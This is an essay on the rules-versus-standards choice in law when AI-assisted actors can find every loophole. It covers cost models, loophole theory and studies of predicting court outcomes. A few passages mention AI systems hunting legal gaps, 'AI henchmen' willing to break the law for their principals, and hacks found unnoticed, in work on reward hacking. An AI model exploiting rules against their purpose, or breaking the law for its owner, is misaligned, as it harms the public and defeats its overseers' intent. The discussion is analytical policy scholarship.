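# Rules versus standards against actors able to find every legal loophole

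## What rules, standards and loopholes are

Lawmakers can write a precise command in advance, or they can state a general duty and leave courts and regulators to work out later what it requires in a particular case. Legal scholars call the precise command a rule and the general duty a standard. Lawmakers face this choice in every field of law, from road traffic to tax, and they have usually made it on the assumption that few people have the resources to study every word of the law that applies to them. Highly capable AI, working on the orders of a person or a firm, puts that assumption in doubt.

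Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates rules and standards with two ways of regulating speed. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because whether a driver has broken it depends only on the car's speed. A duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge has to consider the weather, the traffic and the road before deciding whether the driver broke the law.

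The underlying difference between rules and standards is when their content is decided. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow made this distinction in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which also compares the costs of writing, learning and applying each form. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard bans the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide, after the spill, which ones those are. When the content is decided is a separate matter from how detailed it is. Tax codes, for example, consist largely of rules, yet they draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what payment seemed appropriate.

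Rules fixed in advance fit some cases badly. Under a 65 mph speed limit, a driver doing 75 on an empty, dry, straight road at dawn breaks the law but endangers almost nobody, while a driver doing 64 in thick fog complies but endangers everyone nearby. Lawyers call the limit overinclusive because it prohibits the first driver's harmless speed, and underinclusive because it allows the second driver's dangerous one. Lawmakers can add exceptions for fog, ice and ambulances, but they have to think of each one beforehand, and they will miss some. In theory, a standard avoids both errors because the judge can consider conditions such as fog. In practice, under a standard some drivers will go too fast without realising it, others will drive slower than they need to out of caution, and judges will also make mistakes.

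### The scale between them

Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum, along which a law can move without any change in its wording. A speed limit remains a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes in effect a standard if they excuse speeders often and unpredictably. Precedent can turn part of a standard into a rule. Suppose that landlords must provide "habitable" flats, and a court holds that a flat without heating fails the test. Once later courts treat that decision as settling the matter, every landlord knows in advance that an unheated flat is illegal.

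A standard can work like a rule even without precedent, if people can tell what the decision-maker will do. Kaplow supposes that a law bans "hazardous" releases and everyone knows the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals. The ban then works almost exactly as a published list would. A law's place on the scale depends on how much of its content people can know before they act, whatever words the legislature chose. A standard can therefore become more like a rule for one person alone, because that person has become better at predicting courts.

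Most bodies of law mix rules and standards. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, finds both in the procedural code of the US federal courts. A rule lets anyone "at least 18 years old" who is not a party deliver court papers, while a standard requires judges to disallow requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative". Tax law leans towards rules and antitrust law towards standards. Clermont considers the distinction too vague to be of much technical use and prefers to ask whether a law sets out a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or calls for factors that a judge must weigh by degree. That is probably a cleaner way to sort legal texts, but for studying loopholes it is more useful to ask whether the law's content is settled before or after people act, because people can only plan around what they can know in advance.

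### Loopholes, avoidance and arbitrage

A loophole is a course of action that complies with the words of a law but defeats its purpose. Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after ten at night. A reveller plays a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep. The reveller has done nothing illegal, although the ban exists to let people sleep. The rule may make matters worse if other revellers turn their music up to the permitted maximum. The town can respond with a patch, a change in the law that closes the one loophole, perhaps by lowering the limit near open windows, but the reveller can then look for another loophole.

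Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which reduces tax by methods that comply with the wording of the law, from evasion, which reduces it by breaking the law. A trader who hides income evades tax, while one who takes the same income in a legal form taxed at a lower rate avoids it. The distinction can be unclear, since a court may decide years later that the chosen form did not qualify. Some scholars call conduct near the border between the two "avoision". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) counts conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and benefits the actor more than straightforward compliance.

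Regulatory arbitrage, a related practice, means choosing a legal form or jurisdiction to get lighter treatment for the same economic activity. For example, a shipowner might register a vessel in Panama and keep sailing it on the same routes. Arbitrage need not involve a loophole in any single law. Panama openly offers its register to foreign owners, and the shipowner takes advantage of the difference between its law and another country's.

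*A Theory of Loopholes* (Katz, 2010) compares loopholes to voting. It rejects, for most cases, the usual explanation that loopholes come from a mismatch between text and purpose, as in the speed limit example. Suppose a committee of three must choose among plans A, B and C. One member ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; the last ranks them C, A, B. In two-way votes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so whoever sets the order of voting can pick the winner. If A meets B first and the survivor meets C, then C wins; if B meets C first and the survivor meets A, then A wins. Nobody has cheated or drafted a vote badly. Katz holds that all legal rules resemble voting rules in this respect, and concludes that a lawyer who exploits them deserves no more blame than a shrewd parliamentarian.

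Sandroni and Katz (2023), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, formalized the idea and proved that every legal system meeting their conditions of reasonableness is open to manipulation by schemes that involve no lie and no breach of law. They also proved that rules against such schemes can have only limited success. If they are right, neither better drafting nor a general clause against abuse will close every loophole. Their proofs don't establish how much manipulation will happen, which depends on who looks for loopholes and how much effort and money the search takes.

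### The searching actor

Finding loopholes has so far been skilled human work. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings, according to the security researcher Bruce Schneier in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). Schneier compares the tax lawyers and accountants who search this material to hackers looking for flaws in software. The lawyers and accountants are expensive, they get tired, and none of them knows all the material.

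A searching actor is a regulated person or firm able to examine every legal option open to it with little effort. Schneier's essay describes how one could arise if someone gave an AI the world's financial information, all its laws and regulations, and a constant supply of news, and set it the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected this to produce "all sorts of novel hacks", some too complicated for any human to notice. A hack, in this sense, follows the rules of a system while subverting their intent.

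In 2021 Schneier also thought that ambiguity would hold such systems back for a while, because vague legal language is hard to turn into code. That reservation is now out of date. Kolt (2026) reports in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI systems now interpret contracts, research statutes and even perform parts of judicial decision-making.

The "maximum profit legally" scenario doesn't require an AI to disobey its owner. The owner lawfully asks for gaps in the law, and the AI supplies them. A more obedient AI makes the search more reliable. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that developers have mainly trained their systems to follow users' instructions, serve the developer's interests and avoid harmful behaviour. A request to list the weak points of a customs code is compatible with all of that, unless the developer counts avoidance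 as a harm. Schneier thought systems that stumble on a hack while pursuing some other goal were more dangerous, because nobody might ever find out.

Making the AI obey the law as well as its owner would not be enough either. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents that do so. They are concerned with what their Lawfare essay calls "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law when it suits them. Their proposal therefore deals with evasion but not avoidance. A law-following agent would refuse to forge an invoice, but it would have no such reason to refuse to look for a gap in the law, since using the gap is legal.

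An AI might in principle respect the spirit of the law too. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of an "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who treats the law as a source of duties and not merely as a way to predict penalties. Kolt suggests that an agent with this attitude might serve a law's purpose as well as its wording. Whether anyone can build such an agent is an open question. Even if someone can, its owner will want to know why it should refuse to look for gaps in the law when the owner may lawfully pay a human adviser to find them.

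An actor searching for loopholes needs three abilities, which I treat separately because one may improve faster than the others. The most obvious is finding gaps in the text. Many gaps appear only when someone reads several individually sensible provisions together, and there are soon too many combinations for any team of lawyers to check. Language models already search real regulations for exploitable gaps, in work such as *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026).

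Another ability is predicting how a court or agency will decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. To such a person, the law is a prediction of what courts will do. Suppose drivers have a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the local judges never penalise anyone below 72 on a dry day. This standard becomes a speed limit of 72 on dry days, but only for a driver who can work out what the judges will do.

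The remaining ability is arranging facts and documents to fit a rule. The European Union's AI Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could add a human who nominally makes each decision on the machine's advice, and then argue that its product falls outside the definition. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk to the public may hardly change. Relabelling an activity does not always work, though. US courts created a defence to patent infringement for "experimental use", and several defendants who claimed it for money-making activities have lost.

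### The choice facing lawmakers

Against an actor with these abilities lawmakers face a dilemma. The actor can exploit a precise rule, and it can contest a vague standard.

Loopholes are mainly a problem for rules. A rule against noise "above 100 decibels" misses quieter noise that is still "loud enough to keep people awake". Anyone who reads the rule can see this gap, which remains until the legislature amends the text. The law professor Anthony Casey, whom Clermont cites, says that people who know the exact content of a law are better equipped to find its loopholes. Casey adds that fixed content also stops the government from twisting the law in its own favour after the event. A legislature that gives up rules to defeat loopholes therefore weakens this protection, including for people who never looked for a loophole.

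Prediction mainly threatens standards. Standards work partly because people don't know exactly where the line is, so cautious people, as Korobkin notes, stay well on the legal side of it. An actor with accurate forecasts doesn't need that margin and can go right up to the line. When the forecast is close to even, the actor can argue its case in court. Lawsuits are more likely under standards because each side tends to read an ambiguous situation in its own favour. An appeal court also has more trouble spotting a misapplied standard than a misapplied rule.

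An actor can undermine both rules and standards by arranging the facts. Under a rule, it changes the one fact that triggers the law, such as the presence of a human reviewer, and leaves the rest of its business as it was. Under a standard, it prepares the evidence a judge will later use to infer what was reasonable or what the purpose was, such as minutes, valuations and a memo that gives a commercial reason. How far this works depends on whether the court is willing and able to look beyond the paperwork.

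Schneier's essay for the Belfer Center describes systems with many interacting rules as particularly easy to hack, and systems that run on flexible norms as even more vulnerable because they are open to interpretation. The essay does not settle this dilemma. Which weakness harms the public more is largely a question of fact, and depends on how well anyone can predict a court's decisions and whether legislatures can close loopholes faster than a searching actor finds new ones.

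## Economic models of the choice between rules and standards

Economists treat the choice between rules and standards mainly as a question of cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow pointed out that the costs of the two forms arise at different times. A legislature that writes a rule does the research and drafting once, before anyone acts. A legislature that writes a standard skips most of this work, but people then have to pay lawyers to tell them what the standard requires, and courts have to apply it case by case. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost only when the same situation comes up often.

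Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. Over n cases the rule costs 100 + n and the standard costs 10 + 4n, so they cost the same at 30 cases. The standard is cheaper if fewer cases arise (50 against 110 for 10 cases), and the rule is cheaper if more do (1,100 against 4,010 for 1,000 cases).

Capable AI could change all of these numbers. If it halves the cost of predicting and applying the standard, from 4 to 2, the rule becomes cheaper only above 90 cases. If instead it cuts the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 40, the rule becomes cheaper above 10 cases. If it does both, the threshold is 30 again, so cheaper legal work is not in itself a reason to prefer either a rule or a standard.

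Kaplow counts it as an advantage of rules that people can easily find out what the law requires, because this makes them more likely to comply. But actors who want to get around a rule use the same knowledge to look for loopholes, so the rule may achieve less the better they know it.

### Rare cases that become common

The law professor David Weisbach applied this problem to tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He argues that rare transactions become common once taxpayers can save money by using them. People who draft tax rules concentrate on common transactions, and Kaplow's reasoning supports this only if rare transactions stay rare, so that a special provision for them isn't worth the cost of writing.

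Suppose a country taxes the sale of a building but not the grant of a lease. The drafters ignore 99-year leases with all the rent due on the first day, because hardly anyone signs one. Then owners notice that such a lease brings in roughly the price of the building, free of tax. Within a few years it is the normal way to dispose of a building. The drafters had wrongly assumed that their rule would not affect how many people signed such leases.

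Kaplow's arithmetic can include this. Suppose each case that exploits a gap in the rule does 5 units of harm to the public, and a court applying the standard would have caught it. If a share s of cases do so, the rule costs 1 + 5s per case and is cheaper than the standard only if there are more than 90/(3 − 5s) cases.

| Share of cases that use the gap | Number of cases above which the rule is cheaper |
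|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 30% | 60 |
| 50% | 180 |
| 60% or more | Never |

The rule remains a reasonable choice while only a few people can afford the advice needed to find a gap in it. Once a cheap AI adviser can show everyone the gap, the share of people who exploit it could pass 60 per cent. Above that level, the rule on its own is worse than the standard, however many cases there are.

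Weisbach proposes keeping the rules and adding a standard as a backstop. The standard lets the tax authority and the courts disregard an arrangement that abuses the rules, so they can tax the 99-year lease as a sale. Drafters then don't need to write a provision for long leases, or for the next device that replaces them, and the rules can stay simple. Kaplow conceded in 1997 that schemes to get around simple tax commands may make complexity unavoidable. If it works, a backstop could deal with such schemes without making the rules more complex.

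In the invented figures, writing both the rule and the backstop costs 110. If one case in ten leads to an argument under the backstop, at an extra cost of 4, the average case costs 1.4. The combination is then cheaper than a standard alone if there are more than 38 cases. It is cheaper than a bare rule from the fifth case onwards if actors exploit the bare rule's gap in half of all cases.

The result depends on officials using the backstop and courts upholding it. If officials rarely invoke it, taxpayers will go on using the gap much as before. In 1995 the US Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships, a business form that advisers often used in tax schemes. *What's in a name*, a law review article, argues that the regulation failed and examines how practitioners, the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury each contributed. The article proposes a better version of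 the same regulation, so it criticizes how the government carried out Weisbach's idea more than the idea itself. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, calls anti-abuse provisions "notoriously difficult to apply", particularly in common-law countries with long and detailed tax statutes, but arguably essential to public trust in the tax system.

### When the regulated firm moves first

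Weisbach later co-wrote a model in which standards, rather than rules, are open to manipulation. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that does not know what its requirements will cost the firms it regulates. The example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Each bank can hold a high or a low level of capital. Each bank that holds the high level makes the banking system safer, which is worth 0.5 to the public. Holding that level costs some banks 0.1 and others 1, and only the bank itself knows which. The regulator has to set a single requirement for all of them.

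A regulator using a rule must set the capital requirement before it sees any bank act. If it thinks every share of low-cost banks, from none to all, is equally likely, it expects a high requirement to cost 0.55 on average, more than the benefit of 0.5. The best rule therefore requires only low capital, and the public gains nothing.

With a standard, the regulator announces that banks must take "due care" and waits to see how they respond. Low-cost banks raise their capital at once, because each takes its own low costs as a sign that other banks have low costs too, and so expects a strict requirement. High-cost banks expect a lenient requirement, by the same reasoning, and don't raise theirs. If more than 55 per cent of banks have raised their capital, the regulator demands high capital from everyone. Otherwise it accepts low capital. Banks that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to adjust their capital.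 After those payments, the standard yields an average gain of 0.076 per bank. The gain falls to 0.046 when the regulator starts with a better idea of the share of low-cost banks, because it has less to learn from watching how banks respond.

The gain also depends on the cost of adjustment. In the model, if adjusting costs a low-cost bank more than the high capital itself (0.1 in the example), all the banks make the same first move. The regulator then learns nothing from that move, and the standard does no better than the best rule.

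Banks give honest signals in this model because none of them is large enough to affect the outcome. A single large bank would behave differently. Suppose it has low costs, but changing course later would cost it 0.45. It can start with low capital and wait. Forcing it to raise its capital would then cost 0.55 in total for a public benefit of 0.5, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits would not do it. A rule removes this opportunity because it commits the regulator in advance.

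AI could give small firms the same influence as a large one. If thousands of them took advice from one system that planned for them as a group, their decisions would look independent to the regulator but would together amount to a large player's bluff. The model does not cover this case, but its favorable result for standards depends on firms acting separately.

Kotowski and colleagues describe rules as immune to this kind of posturing. They also assume that the regulator can observe what each bank does and enforce every rule perfectly, and they note that this excludes the avoidance discussed in Weisbach's 1999 article. So no bank in the model can meet a capital rule by relabelling its debt as shares. The model identifies a real weakness of standards, but it can't show whether that weakness is worse than the loopholes in rules.

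### Whether principles can be more certain than rules

In *Rules and principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, compares the certainty given by rules with that given by principles, which are broad standards that state what the law is for. He argues that rules give more certainty in simple, stable fields, but that principles can give more where the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake. He therefore disputes the claim, made by most defenders of rules, that rules are at least certain, whatever their other faults.

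*Making tax law more certain* turns this claim into a design for a tax statute. Parliament first enacts a few binding, overarching principles, including a general one against avoidance. It then writes perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions, as examples of how the principles apply. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle prevails. Weisbach would decide most cases by the rules and use the standard against abuse. Braithwaite would decide every case by principle, and a taxpayer who had followed a rule to the letter could still lose.

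A single principle may make the law more certain than detailed rules do when a transaction involves many rules at once. Suppose that a transaction touches 20 provisions, and that each has an independent 97 per cent chance of meaning what a careful reader thinks it means. The reader will be right about all 20 only 54 per cent of the time. A principle that courts apply as people expect in 80 per cent of cases would be a better guide. With only two provisions, the rules would be the better guide, because the reader would be right about both 94 per cent of the time.

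Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, studied how inspectors enforced nursing home regulations and found that they did not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. By reliability they meant how closely repeated measurements agree. They also described a "reliability paradox", in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole body of law less so. This could happen if, for example, inspectors faced several hundred precise items, had time for only some, and each chose different ones.

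The study undermines the assumption that precise wording produces consistent decisions. It is weaker evidence about tax, because nursing homes are not usually trying to get around the inspector's checklist with expert advice. Inspectors can also be consistent even when people cannot predict how the law will apply before they act.

*Simple rules for a complex regulatory world* draws the opposite conclusion about complex fields. It argues that complexity in financial regulation encourages regulatory arbitrage and mistakes by regulators, and it recommends a small number of simple rules. Braithwaite would probably agree that a thick rulebook does harm. But an actor searching for loopholes will still find the limits of a simple rule, so the proposal works only if the rule is so broad that little valuable activity lies outside it. Duff thinks Braithwaite's mixture of principles and detailed rules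 could reduce complexity and help courts apply anti-abuse provisions more consistently.

An actor able to search for every loophole changes Braithwaite's comparison, because the law is no longer equally certain for everyone. Much of the doubt about the 20 provisions comes from the limits of human readers, and an AI system that can check every combination may remove most of it. The rules then become certain for the actor but stay obscure to a small business. A legislature might choose binding principles for that reason alone, since they would narrow this gap in certainty even if they were no more certain than rules on average. *Making tax law more certain* also recognises that judges may return to their old habit of putting the rule first, in which case the scheme would work like an ordinary tax code and the principles would serve only as a preamble.

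### Laws that weigh several criteria

Weisbach and Braithwaite both hope that a better legal form will leave fewer loopholes. Katz, who compares most loopholes to the manipulation of a committee's votes, is much less hopeful. A judge usually decides alone, but Katz's blog essay *The Real Reason for Loopholes* describes legal decisions as "multi-criterial", an idea it credits chiefly to the legal scholars Bruce Chapman and Matthew Spitzer. A decision may depend on harm to others, harm to oneself, consent and good faith. Each criterion gives its own ranking of the options, much as each committee member does, so combining the criteria can produce the same paradoxes as combining votes.

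Sandroni and Katz model a legal system as a function that takes the options open to a person and returns the legal ones. Someone can manipulate the system if removing or adding an option makes another option legal. They show that a system cannot be manipulated in either way only if it uses a single ranking of every conceivable act and permits only the highest-ranked of those available.

No acceptable legal system could work from such a list. Suppose a gang threatens someone with severe pain unless they help rob a bank. The law excuses the person for helping, so helping and suffering the pain are both legal and must rank equally. A choice between severe pain and losing one's own manuscript affects nobody else, so the law allows either, and these two must also rank equally. Helping with the robbery must then rank equally with losing the manuscript. Yet no court would excuse someone who helped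 rob a bank to save a manuscript, so no single ranking can produce the law's sensible answers in all three cases.

A dispute between lenders shows how someone can profit from this. Three lenders, A, B and C, take the same property as security. A lends first but fails to register the loan. B knows about A's loan, lends anyway and registers. C lends and registers last, without knowing about A's loan. A has priority over B, because B knew. B has priority over C, because B registered earlier. C has priority over A, because A never registered. In a lawsuit between A and C alone, A loses. But if the courts favour A when all three are present, A can win by bringing B into the case.

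Sandroni and Katz also prove that combining legal doctrines can create loopholes even when nobody could manipulate any of the doctrines on its own. Their result covers every method of combination that follows the doctrines whenever all the relevant ones agree. With at least two doctrines and three options, no such method can guarantee a combined law that resists even one of the two manoeuvres. Lawmakers therefore can't rule out loopholes by checking each doctrine separately, although the result doesn't imply that every pair of doctrines produces one.

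Rules against circumvention run into a similar difficulty. A person under deadly attack may kill the attacker only if escape is impossible, so someone who wants a lawful excuse to kill could remove the escape route first. The law can respond by keeping the killing illegal for anyone who once had a way out. The planner then arranges from the start to be somewhere without one, and the law has to look back further still. Debtors use the same tactic when they transfer assets to favoured creditors long enough before a bankruptcy. Sandroni and Katz prove that only a "strict" law is completely safe from such planning. Under a strict law, an act is always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives, so there would be no defence of self-defence or duress.

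These proofs define manipulation very broadly. The definition covers people cornered by bad luck as well as those who arranged to be cornered, although the law is meant to excuse the former. Sandroni and Katz reply that a law with no master ranking has no clear overall goal, so it is hard to say which uses defeat its purpose. That may be true of a whole legal system, but the purpose of a tax on building sales is clear enough for a court to recognise a disguised sale.

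Voting paradoxes also probably don't explain most loopholes. A noise limit of 100 decibels has only one criterion, and a reveller who stays at 99 is exploiting an ordinary mismatch between the limit and its purpose. Katz's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* challenges the mismatch explanation with two counterexamples. People have found ways round the laws of dictatorships, although no dictator is bound by the wording, and people often feel better about misleading someone than about lying, even when no law is involved. These examples suggest that mismatch isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how much of tax avoidance it accounts for. Sandroni and Katz present their theory as a complement to the usual one.

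Another objection is that some loopholes are deliberate. The blog post *More Random Hypocrisy* groups Katz's theory with those that treat the law's hypocrisy as mainly accidental. If a legislature knowingly created a gap at a lobbyist's request, voting theory does little to explain it, and perhaps nobody in power wants to close it.

### Whether an exhaustive search runs out

Even if no legal system can be free of loopholes, the number worth using might become small. Suppose a tax code has 100 gaps, actors find all of them, and the legislature patches each one. A patch is new legal text, so it may open new gaps. If each patch opens 0.5 new gaps on average, the legislature needs 100 patches, then 50, then 25 and so on, and the process ends after about 200 patches. If each patch opens r new gaps on average and r is below 1, the total is 100/(1 − r), which is 1,000 patches at r = 0.9. At r =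 1 the number of gaps stays at 100, and above 1 it grows.

A search that ends in theory may still take a very long time. If the legislature passes one bill a year that patches every known gap, fewer than one gap remains after seven years when r = 0.5, and after 44 years when r = 0.9.

The value of r probably depends on how long the law already is. In a longer code, a new provision can interact with more existing ones, so it has more chances to open a gap. Suppose the code has 2,000 provisions, and a patch has a 1 in 4,000 chance of creating a gap with each of them. Then r is 0.5. After 200 patches, the code has 2,200 provisions and r is 0.55. If the code reaches 4,000 provisions, r is 1 and patching stops making progress. Experiments in which AI models search for loopholes over repeated rounds of patching can estimate r for small sets of rules, but a national tax code is far larger.

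Patches don't have to add text. A country that taxes sales and long leases the same way removes the reason to disguise one as the other, and may make several older provisions unnecessary. Such a patch can close many gaps without opening new ones. A backstop standard can also cover a whole family of schemes, but it brings the problems of prediction and proof that come with standards. Exceptions and special definitions are the patches most likely to push r towards 1.

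The arithmetic also leaves out new gaps from other sources, such as laws passed for purposes other than patching and new business transactions that no drafter foresaw. If these sources add 20 gaps a year and r is 0.5, the number of gaps settles at 40 despite annual patching. The legislature also has to learn about a gap before it can patch it, and an actor who finds a useful one has every reason to keep it secret.

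An actor may also stop looking for gaps because using one costs money, even when finding it costs nothing. Sandroni and Katz mention the taxpayer who gives income-producing property to someone in a lower tax bracket. This saves tax, but the taxpayer no longer owns the property. That may hardly matter within a close family, but it would defeat the point if the recipient were a stranger. Cheap AI removes the cost of finding the scheme and drafting the papers, but not the cost of giving up the property. A legislature that can't close every gap can still require such a change before granting a tax benefit, and many gaps would then not be worth using.

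## Uncertain standards and the prediction of court decisions

A backstop standard works partly because people don't know how far they can go before a court will apply it. But *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that an uncertain standard can deter firms too little as well as too much, even if they care only about average profit.

An earlier version of the model, in Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), uses the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks onto neighbouring fields. The railway earns more if it runs more trains or spends less on spark arresters. After a fire, a court decides whether the risk was unreasonable, and if it was, the railway pays for all the damage. The railway can only roughly predict how much risk the court will consider unreasonable.

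This uncertainty has two opposing effects. The court may find the railway not liable, so the railway expects to pay for only part of the damage it causes, which is a reason to take too little care. But each extra precaution also makes it more likely to pay nothing, which is a reason to take too much.

The balance between the two effects depends on four quantities, measured at the level of risk that is best for society. F is the probability that the court holds the railway liable, L is the expected damage, and F′ and L′ are the amounts by which one more unit of risk raises F and L. The railway has a reason to take more risk than is best for society if (1 − F)L′ is larger than F′L, and less if it is smaller. Suppose F is 50 per cent, and one more unit of risk adds 1 to the expected damage and 5 percentage points to the probability of liability. If the expected damage is 10, (1 − F)L′ and F′L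 both equal 0.5 and the railway chooses the best level. If the expected damage is 30, F′L rises to 1.5 and the railway takes too little risk. If it is 4, F′L falls to 0.2 and the railway takes too much.

The railway is overly cautious only because a slight breach makes it liable for all the damage. If the court charged it only for the damage beyond what the law allowed, a slight breach would cost it almost nothing, and it would have no reason to stay well within the limit. Uncertainty about the standard would then only weaken deterrence.

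### What a forecast changes

Suppose a firm gains 1 for each unit of aggressiveness in its tax planning, up to 60. The legal limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and the authorities impose a fixed penalty for every breach.

If the penalty is 30, each unit above 40 gains the firm 1 but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of paying the penalty, an expected cost of 1.5. The firm therefore stops at 40. If it can predict the limit, it goes right up to it, to 50 on average, so prediction weakens the law.

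If the penalty is 10, each further unit adds only 0.5 to the expected penalty, so the firm goes all the way to 60, pays the penalty and keeps 50. A firm that can predict the limit stops there if the limit is above 50, because it then keeps more than 50. Otherwise it still goes to 60 and pays. Its aggressiveness averages 57.5 instead of 60, so prediction slightly strengthens the law.

| Penalty | Aggressiveness without prediction | Average aggressiveness with prediction |
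|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 57.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 |

Prediction strengthens deterrence when the penalty is below 20 and weakens it when the penalty is above 20. At 20, one more unit gains the firm as much as it expects to lose. The firm profits from the forecast in both cases. With a penalty of 30 it keeps 50 on average instead of 40, and with a penalty of 10 it keeps 52.5 instead of 50. It will therefore want the forecast whether or not the public benefits.

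The firm responds to the penalty it expects to pay. If the authorities catch only one breach in three, a penalty of 30 works like a penalty of 10. Prediction could therefore improve compliance in a field with few inspections and reduce it in one with strict enforcement.

Higher penalties can't restore the lost caution. A firm that can predict the court's decision stays within the limit if the penalty is above 20, but no penalty makes it stay further inside. The courts could lower that firm's average to 45 by shifting the range down by 5, to between 35 and 55. But with a penalty of 30, a firm that can't predict the decision would then go down to 35.

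Prediction matters less when the penalty grows with the size of the breach. Suppose the firm pays 2 for each unit above the limit. Without a forecast, it stops at 50, where one more unit has an even chance of costing 2. With a forecast, it goes up to the limit, which is also 50 on average. If each unit does 1 of harm and lawmakers want the firm to stop at 50, the rate of 2 follows the traditional advice to divide the harm by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that this advice works for penalties on the excess but generally fails for fixed fines. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, found that under other penalty systems the best penalty can be higher or lower than this formula gives.

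### How well anyone can predict a court

A real forecast will usually narrow the range without identifying the limit. If the firm facing a penalty of 30 learned only whether the limit was above or below 50, it would stop at 50 if the limit was above and at 40 if it was below. Its average would rise to 45, half the increase that a perfect forecast would allow.

Most research on predicting courts has studied the US Supreme Court. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, describes a contest between a program and legal experts to predict the Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. The program used six facts about each case, such as the issue and the court it came from. It got 75 per cent of the cases right, and the experts got 59 per cent. In 2017 Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported 70 per cent accuracy for a program tested on nearly two centuries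 of decisions.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to choose ones it is inclined to reverse. The side that appeals has historically won at least 66 per cent of the time, according to Feldman (2026). When Stiglitz applied both methods to the term that began in October 2024, they predicted 72 and 75 per cent of the cases correctly, while guessing "reverse" every time would have been correct in 73 per cent.

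Stiglitz also trained an open language model on briefs, lower-court decisions and transcripts of oral argument from the 2010 to 2023 terms. On the 2024 term, it predicted 82 per cent of cases and 74 per cent of individual votes correctly. A website that pools human forecasts got 76 per cent of the cases right. The term had fewer than sixty cases, and the model got about five more right than always guessing "reverse" would have. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by only about six percentage points on average. This is a better sign than its lead in accuracy, because a firm deciding how close to go to a legal line needs to know how far it can trust the forecast.

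The model made its predictions after oral argument, long after the conduct in dispute, but a tax planner needs a forecast before signing anything. Transcripts of oral argument improved accuracy in areas such as criminal procedure, but not in federal tax cases. A useful forecast of a tax ruling may therefore be possible without them, though one term contains too few tax cases to be sure.

General-purpose models have had mixed results. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case of the 2025 term. The usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court settled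 on narrow technical grounds. An actor looking for loopholes would often depend on such grounds, though newer models may handle them better.

In 2016 Aletras and colleagues used text to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, and a later study by Medvedeva and colleagues, which *DRAssist* (2025) reviews, averaged 75 per cent accuracy on that court's cases. Many studies of this kind have a more basic flaw, which is that they use the text of the judgments. A judge who has already decided a case tends to set out the facts that support the decision, so a program that reads this account can pick up hints of the answer. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) object that many studies use such information, which no litigant had before the court ruled.

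Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by using only documents filed before the outcome. They collected 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states, and at each filing their program predicted whether the case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only about one filing in twenty produced such a forecast.

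The hardest cases to predict were disputes over business, intellectual property and property, and cases with a corporation on either side. Actors who search for loopholes are likely to be involved in many such cases. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in easy cases but hardly helped in difficult ones, and forecasts didn't become more certain as a case went on. These findings give little support to the claim that prediction will end legal uncertainty.

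Still, a predictor could probably do better than 61 per cent. The program mostly compared each case statistically with similar earlier ones, and did not reason through the law as a current language model can. It also lacked facts that only the parties knew, some of which a firm planning its own transaction would have. Lera and colleagues can't tell how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the law and how much from those missing facts. Their data also cover only disputes that went to court, and the most predictable ones may never get that far.

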